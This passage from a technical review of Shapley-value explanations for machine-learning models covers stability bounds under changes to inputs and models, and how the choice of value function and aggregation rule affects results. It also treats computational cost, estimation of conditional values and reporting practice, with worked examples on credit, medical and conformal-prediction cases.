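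Every marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so if no coalition value changes by more than ε, no Shapley value changes by more than 2ε. With d attributions, the Euclidean distance between the old and new explanations is at most 2ε·√d. The same bounds hold for the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out. The mean when included averages coalition values without subtracting any, so each score changes by at most ε. This smaller factor is not much of an advantage, since halving all the scores of any aggregation rule would also halve its bound.

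For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the formula that Lin and colleagues give for M becomes

M = ½ · √( 2ρ / (1 − ρ²) )

Suppose a classifier has L = 1 and B = 1. At a correlation of 0, the conditional factor g is 1, the same as for the marginal value function. It rises to 2.15 at a correlation of 0.5, 4.08 at 0.9 and 10.97 at 0.99. When two features are nearly copies, a small change in one can completely change what can be inferred about the other.

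The bound does not cover the two-feature model x1 + x2 + x1·x2, whose slope and output are unbounded, but its attributions show the same pattern. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 while x2 stays at 1 increases the output by 0.2. The marginal Shapley values rise by 0.15 for x1 and 0.05 for x2. The conditional values change by about +0.28 and −0.08, because a higher x1 also raises the expected value of x2, which makes the actual value of 1 lower by comparison.

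Lin and colleagues tested the bound with a logistic regression on four simulated features, two of them correlated. They perturbed 50 inputs in random directions and recorded the largest change in the Shapley values for each perturbation size. These changes stayed below the bound. They were larger under conditional replacement than under baseline or marginal replacement, and they grew with the correlation.

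*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (2024) examined plots of a feature's average effect over a whole dataset. It found that plots based on marginal averages were on average more stable than those based on conditional averages when the data changed. This agrees in direction with the theory, though the kind of explanation and the kind of change are both different.

The factor L is a property of the model and multiplies every entry except the conditional term. Developers can reduce it with weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with more weight decay had more stable Shapley values on wine-quality data under baseline, marginal and conditional replacement, and on three image datasets under baseline replacement. Developers who need stable explanations may therefore benefit as much from changing how they train the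 model as from changing the explanation method.

### Changes to the model

The order reverses if the input stays the same and the model changes from f to f′. The bound is then

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ h · (largest difference between f and f′)

The largest difference between two models has to be taken over every conceivable input for a baseline or marginal value function, but only over inputs that can occur for the conditional value function. Two models that agree on every input that can occur therefore get identical conditional attributions.

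Lin and colleagues compared two logistic regressions. One gives the first feature a coefficient of 5 and the second a coefficient of 0, and the other reverses them. When the two features always have the same value, the models make identical predictions on every input that can occur. Their conditional Shapley values were nearly the same, while their baseline and marginal values could differ greatly. This advantage of conditional values shrank as the correlation between the features fell, because the models then gave different predictions for more real inputs.

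Normally distributed features have no strictly impossible combinations unless they are perfectly correlated, so the simple version of the bound would give the conditional value function no advantage. A more detailed version takes probability into account. If two models differ by at most ε in one region and by any amount outside it, the value of a coalition can change by at most

ε·Q + 2B·(1 − Q)

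where Q is the probability that a filled-in input falls in that region. Suppose two classifiers with outputs between −1 and 1 agree exactly except where x2 is below −1. With x1 = 2 and a correlation of 0.5, about 16% of the marginal replacements for x2 fall there, but only about 1% of the conditional ones. The value of feature 1 alone can then differ by up to 0.32 in the marginal game and 0.02 in the conditional game.

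A developer can mislead users by exploiting an explanation's dependence on unrealistic inputs, so stability under changes to the model also matters for security.

### How rules amplify errors in the coalition values

The factor h is the same for Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out, which hides a large difference between them. It assumes only that no single coalition value changes by more than some limit, and so covers the worst possible pattern of changes for each rule. Lin and colleagues also calculate the spectral norm of each rule's matrix. This is the largest factor by which the rule can stretch the Euclidean size of a change in the whole list of 2^d values. For ten features, and so 1,024 coalitions, the two measures are:

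| Rule | h | Spectral norm | Value for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6.3 | √(d + 1) | 3.3 |
| Shapley value | 6.3 | √(2/d) | 0.45 |
| Mean when included | 3.2 | √((d + 1)/2^d) | 0.10 |
| Banzhaf value | 6.3 | 1/2^(d/2 − 1) | 0.06 |

The spectral norm is useful when each coalition value contains its own error, for example because the analyst estimated it from a sample. When a rule averages over many values, their errors tend to cancel out. The Banzhaf value benefits most because it spreads its weight evenly over all 1,024 coalitions. Leave-one-out uses only two values for each feature, so nothing cancels. All ten of its scores also share the value of the full coalition, so an error in that value shifts every score in the same direction.

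If the errors in the coalition values are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, we calculate that the resulting error is 1.41 for a leave-one-out score, 0.22 for a Shapley value and 0.06 for a Banzhaf value. When explaining a prediction, the full coalition's value is usually known exactly, which reduces the leave-one-out error to 1 but does not change the order of the three methods. This comparison assumes that the analyst has estimated all 1,024 values equally well. Leave-one-out needs only 11 of them, so an analyst with a fixed amount of computing time could estimate those far more accurately.

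Lin and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf value has the smallest spectral norm of all linear rules that treat features symmetrically and keep each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest marginal contributions. If the attributions must also add up to the total, the Shapley value has the smallest norm. This second result holds for the whole Weber set, even without the symmetry axiom, so it gives an analyst an independent reason to weight all joining orders equally.

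The least stable rules in the Weber set are those that use a single joining order. With ten features, their norm is 1.98, more than four times that of the Shapley value. An analyst who knows the complete causal order of the features and counts only that order therefore gets an explanation that is more sensitive to errors. A partial order leaves more joining orders to average over, which reduces this sensitivity.

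### What an upper bound leaves open

A bound is an upper limit on how far attributions can move. Attributions from a method with a larger bound do not necessarily move more in practice, because one bound may be much looser than another. When two features were perfectly correlated in the simulation, the bound for the conditional value function was infinite, but the attributions moved by a modest amount.

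Even the finite bounds can be too loose to be informative. With the coefficients that generated the data in the four-feature simulation, L is about 1.48 and h is 4, so the bound allows the Shapley values to move by up to 5.9 for an input change of size 1. But because the model outputs probabilities, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, and the four attributions can never move by more than 4 in total distance. The bound therefore adds no information for input changes larger than about 0.68.

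The bound can also change without any change in the explanation. Subtracting 0.5 from every predicted probability does not change the Shapley values, but it lowers the largest absolute output from 1 to 0.5, which halves the term 2BM. Lin and colleagues call their results conservative and suggest using limits that apply near a particular input instead of everywhere.

For the same reason, comparing the sizes of g and h cannot show which choice matters more. The rule factor varies by no more than two between the rules in the theorem, while the factor for the conditional value function can grow without limit. This difference reflects what the proof assumes about the data as much as how explanations behave. The bounds also compare explanations that use the same value function and rule, so they don't measure how much an explanation changes when the analyst switches either one.

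Stability can also be a defect. Lin and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, until no trained parameters remained. The correlation between the original and new attributions fell to nearly zero for the removal-based methods. On the wine data, it stayed at around 0.5 for Integrated Gradients, so part of that explanation did not depend on what the network had learned.

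## How should someone choose, compute and report both?

Il Idrissi and colleagues propose a three-step procedure. The analyst first chooses a quantity worth explaining, then a value function that equals this quantity when all features are present, and finally an efficient aggregation rule that makes the result easy to interpret.

The quantity being explained need not be a prediction. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) explains confounding, the bias in an estimated treatment effect that arises when something influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. The method runs new regressions for each coalition instead of hiding inputs from one fitted model, because no single fitted model outputs this bias.

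### Which inputs does a credit model use?

An auditor explaining how a bank's model treats an applicant must first decide which output to explain. Many such models compute log-odds and convert them into a probability of default. Suppose that, with a fixed baseline, the log-odds are −4 for no features, 0 for the applicant's debts alone, −2 for missed payments alone and 2 for both. The Shapley values are 4 for debts and 2 for missed payments, and the two features do not interact. The corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 50%, 11.9% and 88.1%. On this scale, the Shapley values are 62 percentage points for debts and 24 for missed payments, and the pair has a Harsanyi dividend of 28 points. An auditor who explains the probability would therefore report a synergy that comes entirely from the conversion.

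The marginal value function fits the second step, because the question is about the fields the program reads. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it as the default for tree-based models of tabular data. They suggest also discussing the conditional version when features are correlated for a structural reason, such as when one column is calculated from another.

A simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) shows how conditional importance could mislead an auditor about which features a model uses. The model is 2·x1 + x3, and an unused feature, x2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. When the explained quantity is the variance of the model's output, x2 has a conditional importance of 1.28 and a marginal importance of 0. With 500 records, x2's conditional importance was statistically significant in all 60 repetitions. An auditor who took this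 as evidence that the model uses x2 would wrongly accuse the bank, and more data would make the auditor more confident in that mistake.

The Shapley value is a reasonable rule here because it divides the whole score among the inputs and accounts for interactions. A Shapley value of zero can result from contributions that cancel out, so the auditor should also look at the separate marginal contributions. Leave-one-out would be a risky substitute because it can give zero to two inputs that the model uses as alternatives.

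### Which measurements carry information about a disease?

A researcher with this question wants to learn about patients, so the explained quantity should involve the actual diagnosis. A simple example shows why. Suppose two measurements are independent and standard normal, the severity of a disease equals x2, and a badly trained model outputs x1. With squared error as the loss, the Shapley values are:

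| Explained quantity | Value function | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the model's output | Conditional | 1 | 0 |
| Reduction in the model's loss | Conditional | −1 | 0 |
| Reduction in the loss of the best possible model | Retrained | 0 | 1 |

Only the last row identifies the informative measurement. The second row shows that x1 makes the model's predictions worse, which is useful for debugging, but x2 gets zero credit in that row because the model ignores x2. The conditional value function can replace retraining only if the model already predicts the disease about as well as the measurements allow.

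The choice of aggregation rule depends on how the researcher will use the result. The Shapley value divides credit among measurements that carry the same information, so it suits a search for anything related to the disease. Someone who wants to drop unnecessary tests should use leave-one-out or MinShap and remove one test at a time. With the marginal value function, a blood test that the model ignores gets no credit, even if it predicts the disease well.

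Medical data add another problem because hospitals often record different measurements. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* that filling in the missing measurements before computing Shapley values biases the attributions. The filled-in data have different correlations from the real data, and the size of the bias varies across coalitions.

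Their method starts with a hospital that has complete records and uses other hospitals' incomplete records only to reduce random error. In simulations, its mean squared error was a third to an eighth of the error from using the first hospital's records alone. On data from several clinical centres, filling in the gaps sometimes gave larger errors than ignoring the other centres. The game uses the marginal value function and the loss of a fixed model, so its attributions show which measurements that model's accuracy depends on. Answering the researcher's question would also require a different value function.

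### What determines the width of a prediction interval?

In *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, Il Idrissi and colleagues explain the width of intervals from conformal prediction, a method that sets the width using a model's errors on data held out from training. For each coalition, they train a new model on the coalition's features, construct its interval and use the interval's width as the coalition's value.

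Suppose the interval has a width of 10 with no features, 6 with feature 1, 9 with feature 2 and 4 with both. The Shapley values are −4.5 for feature 1 and −1.5 for feature 2, where a negative value means that the feature narrows the interval. For the proportional Shapley value, the analyst must first subtract the width for no features from each width. The individual effects are then −4 and −1, and the proportional Shapley values are −4.8 and −1.2. Without the subtraction, feature 2 would get the larger share of the joint narrowing because its width of 9 is larger than feature 1's width of 6, even though feature 2 narrows the interval less. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe a normalised version of the game that includes this subtraction.

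An explanation of the prediction can miss features that affect the width of the interval. In one of their simulations, five features determine the average outcome, five others determine how much the outcome varies, and one is noise. An explanation of the average would miss the second group. The results for the width fell between those for the average and the variance. This makes sense because a model retrained without a feature from the first group makes larger errors and so needs a wider interval.

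The retrained game therefore measures how much each feature helps to narrow the interval. Explaining why one patient's interval is wider than average requires a different value function, which keeps the fitted interval procedure and replaces only its inputs. The simplest conformal method gives everyone an interval of the same width, so every attribution would be zero under this second value function, while the retrained game would give everyone the same non-zero attributions.

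### What the recipe leaves open

Il Idrissi and colleagues leave the first step entirely to the user, and the condition in the second step rules out very little. In the two-feature model x1 + x2 + x1·x2 at (2, 1), the condition fixes the value of both features together at 5. A value function that gives every other coalition 0 would satisfy it, and each feature's Shapley value would then be 2.5, as it would for any two-feature model that outputs 5. The condition also leaves open v(no features), and therefore the total to be shared, as well as the population that supplies the replacement values.

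The third step requires efficiency, which excludes leave-one-out even for questions it suits, such as the effect of a failed sensor. The recipe also gives no general way to choose between efficient rules, for example between equal and proportional sharing.

The order of the steps can also mislead. An analyst who chooses a conditional value function for an image and then picks leave-one-out will get mostly noise, as in the experiments on handwritten digits. It is safer to return to the second step after choosing a rule and check that the combination still answers the question. The recipe also leaves out the amount of computation required, which often limits what an analyst can do.

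### The cost of one coalition

Computing a coalition's value takes one run of the model with a fixed baseline, or one run per reference record with the marginal value function. For a model with 14 features and 1,000 reference records, computing the marginal value function for all 16,384 coalitions would take more than 16 million runs. The conditional value function also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and retraining requires a new model for every coalition.

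For some models, an algorithm can use the model's structure to avoid going through the coalitions one by one. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, worked out when this is possible. In the table, "fast" means that exact Shapley values can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and "hard" means that computing them is NP-hard or at least comparably difficult.

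| Model | Baseline or marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, or tree ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs | Fast | Fast for independent features, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensemble that takes a majority vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

The choice of value function therefore determines whether exact calculation is feasible for the models in the first row. For neural networks, exact calculation is hard even with a fixed baseline. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk (2025) found an exception for binarized neural networks, whose internal values have only two levels. Fixing the network's width makes the calculation tractable, but limiting its depth does not.

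How hard the conditional version is to compute also depends on the aggregation rule. When the data distribution is the list of records in a dataset, a single conditional value is easy to calculate, because the analyst just averages the model's output over the matching records. The difficulty comes from summing over all coalitions. Leave-one-out needs only d + 1 coalition values, so it remains fast even where the conditional Shapley value is hard. The hardness result concerns exact matching, which is rarely useful for continuous features, and it does not rule out good approximations.

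### The cost of combining coalitions

An analyst can avoid evaluating all 2^d coalitions by sampling the orders in which features join. Sampling m orders requires at most m × d coalition values, plus the value of the empty coalition. In the marginal game of the two-feature model, feature 1 contributes 1.5 or 4, depending on the order. Averaging its contribution over 100 random orders estimates the true value of 2.75 with a standard error of 0.125.

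Il Idrissi and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with 16 features, where an exact calculation needs 65,536 models. With 1,000 orders, the calculation was about ten times as fast. It also needed far fewer than the maximum of 16,000 models, because different orders often share coalitions. For a dataset on blog posts with 238 features, they used 50 orders, which required at most 11,900 models.

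They also show how to reuse the sample for another rule by giving each order a new weight. A sample drawn for the Shapley value can then provide the proportional Shapley value without training any more models. Trying a second rule therefore takes little extra computation, while trying a second value function means recalculating the value of every coalition. An analyst who is unsure which rule to use has little reason to report only one.

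The other approach is regression on a sample of coalitions, as in KernelSHAP. Li and colleagues write the solution as

φ = M⁻¹ · ( b + k·1 )

Here M depends only on how often features appear together in the sampled coalitions, b contains the coalition values, 1 is a list of ones, and the number k makes the attributions add up to the total. In the marginal game, M⁻¹·b gives 1.5 and 0.5, the features' individual effects. The total is 4.5, so the correction splits the remaining 2.5 equally, adding 1.25 to each feature and again giving 2.75 and 1.75. The value function affects only b and the total, so an analyst can reuse M with another value function.

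### Ways to estimate conditional values

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compares two general approaches. Monte Carlo methods draw plausible values for the absent features and average the model's outputs. Regression methods train a second model to predict the original model's output from the present features alone.

Monte Carlo methods that assumed the correct shape for the data distribution were usually the most accurate. When the distribution was unknown, the best options were neural networks that generate data, or a separate regression for each coalition, using the same type of model as the one being explained. In one simulation with eight features, a Monte Carlo method that drew from a normal distribution took about 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions. One of the regression methods took under two minutes to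 train and then explained all 250 in half a second. Regression is therefore attractive for a bank that explains thousands of decisions made by the same model.

Regression with powerful models used to be impractical because a separate model had to be trained for every coalition. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial tables, avoids this by taking a new table's records as input and making predictions without further training. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* gives it a table with only the present features for each coalition.

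True conditional values are unknown for real data, so the comparison uses the average squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated coalition value. This equals the estimate's error plus a constant that is the same for every method, so lower scores are better, but no one knows the best possible score. In the table, TabPFN is the version with additional training on real data.

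| Dataset | Features | Ignoring dependence | Best earlier method | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | 8.679 | 1.169 (2 minutes) | 1.136 (2 minutes) |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 9.144 | 1.180 (12 hours) | 1.142 (4 minutes) |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 (2 seconds) | 0.125 (14 minutes) |
| Red wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 (9 hours) | 0.129 (29 minutes) |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 (35 days) | 0.029 (3 days) |

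TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the earlier methods on ordinary processors, so the times are only roughly comparable. TabPFN had the best scores on the first three datasets, where the explained models are smooth. The paper describes it as only marginally worse than the best method on the other datasets. That is fair for the census data but not for the wine data, where its score (lower is better) is almost twice that of a random forest. The other TabPFN versions scored between 0.142 and 0.145 on the wine data, hardly better than a method that ignores the dependence between features. An analyst who explains a random forest should still use tree-based regressions if time allows.

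A simpler way to use TabPFN is to give it the full table once and mark the absent features as missing. This worked badly, with scores between about 5 and 7.3 on the abalone data, probably because TabPFN's training data rarely included tables with whole columns missing. Software that accepts missing values does not necessarily estimate conditional averages.

### Confidence intervals for importance

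Most tools return an importance score without estimating how much it would vary with another sample of data. Gnasso provides confidence intervals for conditional importance when the quantity being explained is the variance of the model's output.

Squaring the difference between a sampled average and the prediction gives an estimate that is too high on average. In the conditional game of the two-feature model, feature 1 alone has the value 5, the same as the prediction at (2, 1), so the true squared difference is 0. When x1 = 2, the output varies around 5 with a variance of 6.75. If the analyst estimates the average from 20 draws, the squared difference will be about 6.75/20 = 0.34 on average. To avoid this error, Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, calculates the difference from the prediction with each half, and multiplies the two differences. Their errors are independent, so the product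 is correct on average.

With 500 records and five independent features, intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the rate fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and larger samples did not solve the problem. Gnasso recommends reporting one joint importance for such features, or estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

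These intervals cover only sampling error, not how much the importance would change under another value function. The simulation with the unused x2 also contradicts Gnasso's description of the result as a statement about the model's internal use of features.

### A checklist for reports

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that a study should report. They illustrate them with a credit-risk model:

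| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and explained output | Gradient-boosted trees, probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. Definition of a feature and display of scores | 14 columns of a table |
| 3. Reference input or population | 1,000 records from the training data |
| 4. Value function or distribution of altered inputs | Marginal |
| 5. Path or way of sampling coalitions | Exact TreeSHAP algorithm |
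| 6. Axioms that hold and fail | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and others hold |
| 7. Approximation error and randomness | None |
| 8. Check that scores depend on the trained model | Similarity below 0.1 to the scores of a randomised model |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10. Known problems in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

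Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when someone adds noise to the input. The ninth item also requires a measure of stability, which the example leaves out. The seventh entry is also too optimistic, because TreeSHAP is exact only for the 1,000 reference records used, and another 1,000 would give slightly different scores.

The checklist has no separate item for the aggregation rule. A reader can often infer the rule from the fifth and sixth items, since "TreeSHAP" implies the Shapley value. But "a sample of 2,000 coalitions" would fit the Banzhaf value just as well, so studies that follow the checklist should also name the rule.

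### Explanation cards for users

A doctor or a loan applicant will rarely know what a marginal value function is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation should also state which conclusions it supports. In its example, a doctor sees that a 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a model of heart disease. If older patients have higher SHAP values for age, the doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older.

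That conclusion can be wrong even in the two-feature model. The marginal attribution to feature 1 is x1 + x1·x2/2 − 0.25. If x2 is −1.5, this equals 0.25·x1 − 0.25, which increases with x1, but the prediction is −0.5·x1 − 1.5, which falls as x1 rises. The attribution to feature 2 also depends on x1, and it falls faster than the attribution to feature 1 rises.

The doctor's card covers the 50 patients most similar to the one in question. It plots their SHAP values for age and shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when only a patient's age is changed. If these two changes are close together, the doctor can use the plot to judge how age affects the prediction, but if they are far apart, the plot does not describe that effect.

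Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values for a group of similar people support the doctor's reading when each feature's attribution depends almost entirely on that feature's own value. Within the group, the model is then close to a sum of separate effects. Günther and colleagues also suggest that cards could help providers of high-risk systems comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires them to help users interpret the output. This requirement applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from August 2028.

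The card uses the marginal value function, which suits a doctor who is checking the model. A doctor who wants to learn about the disease would need a different card, so the choice of value function still matters.

### A model statement

A report on the two-feature model could state both choices as follows:

> We explain the prediction of 5 that the model x1 + x2 + x1·x2 makes for the input (2, 1). To represent an absent feature, we average the model's output over the feature's values in the whole population, regardless of the other feature's value (marginal value function). In this population, both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. The values are 0.5 for no features, 2 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and 5 for both. From these we calculated exact Shapley scores of 2.75 for feature 1 and 1.75 for feature 2. The scores sum to 4.5, the difference between the prediction and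 the average prediction of 0.5. Each score includes half of an interaction worth 2.5, so neither is the effect of changing one feature. The scores describe how the model uses its inputs. To describe what each feature reveals about the output, we would use the conditional value function, which gives scores of 3.75 and 0.75.

The four coalition values here fit in one sentence. Ten features would give 1,024, which an analyst can publish in a small file. Readers could then apply any other aggregation rule without access to the model. To try another value function, they would still need the model and usually the data.
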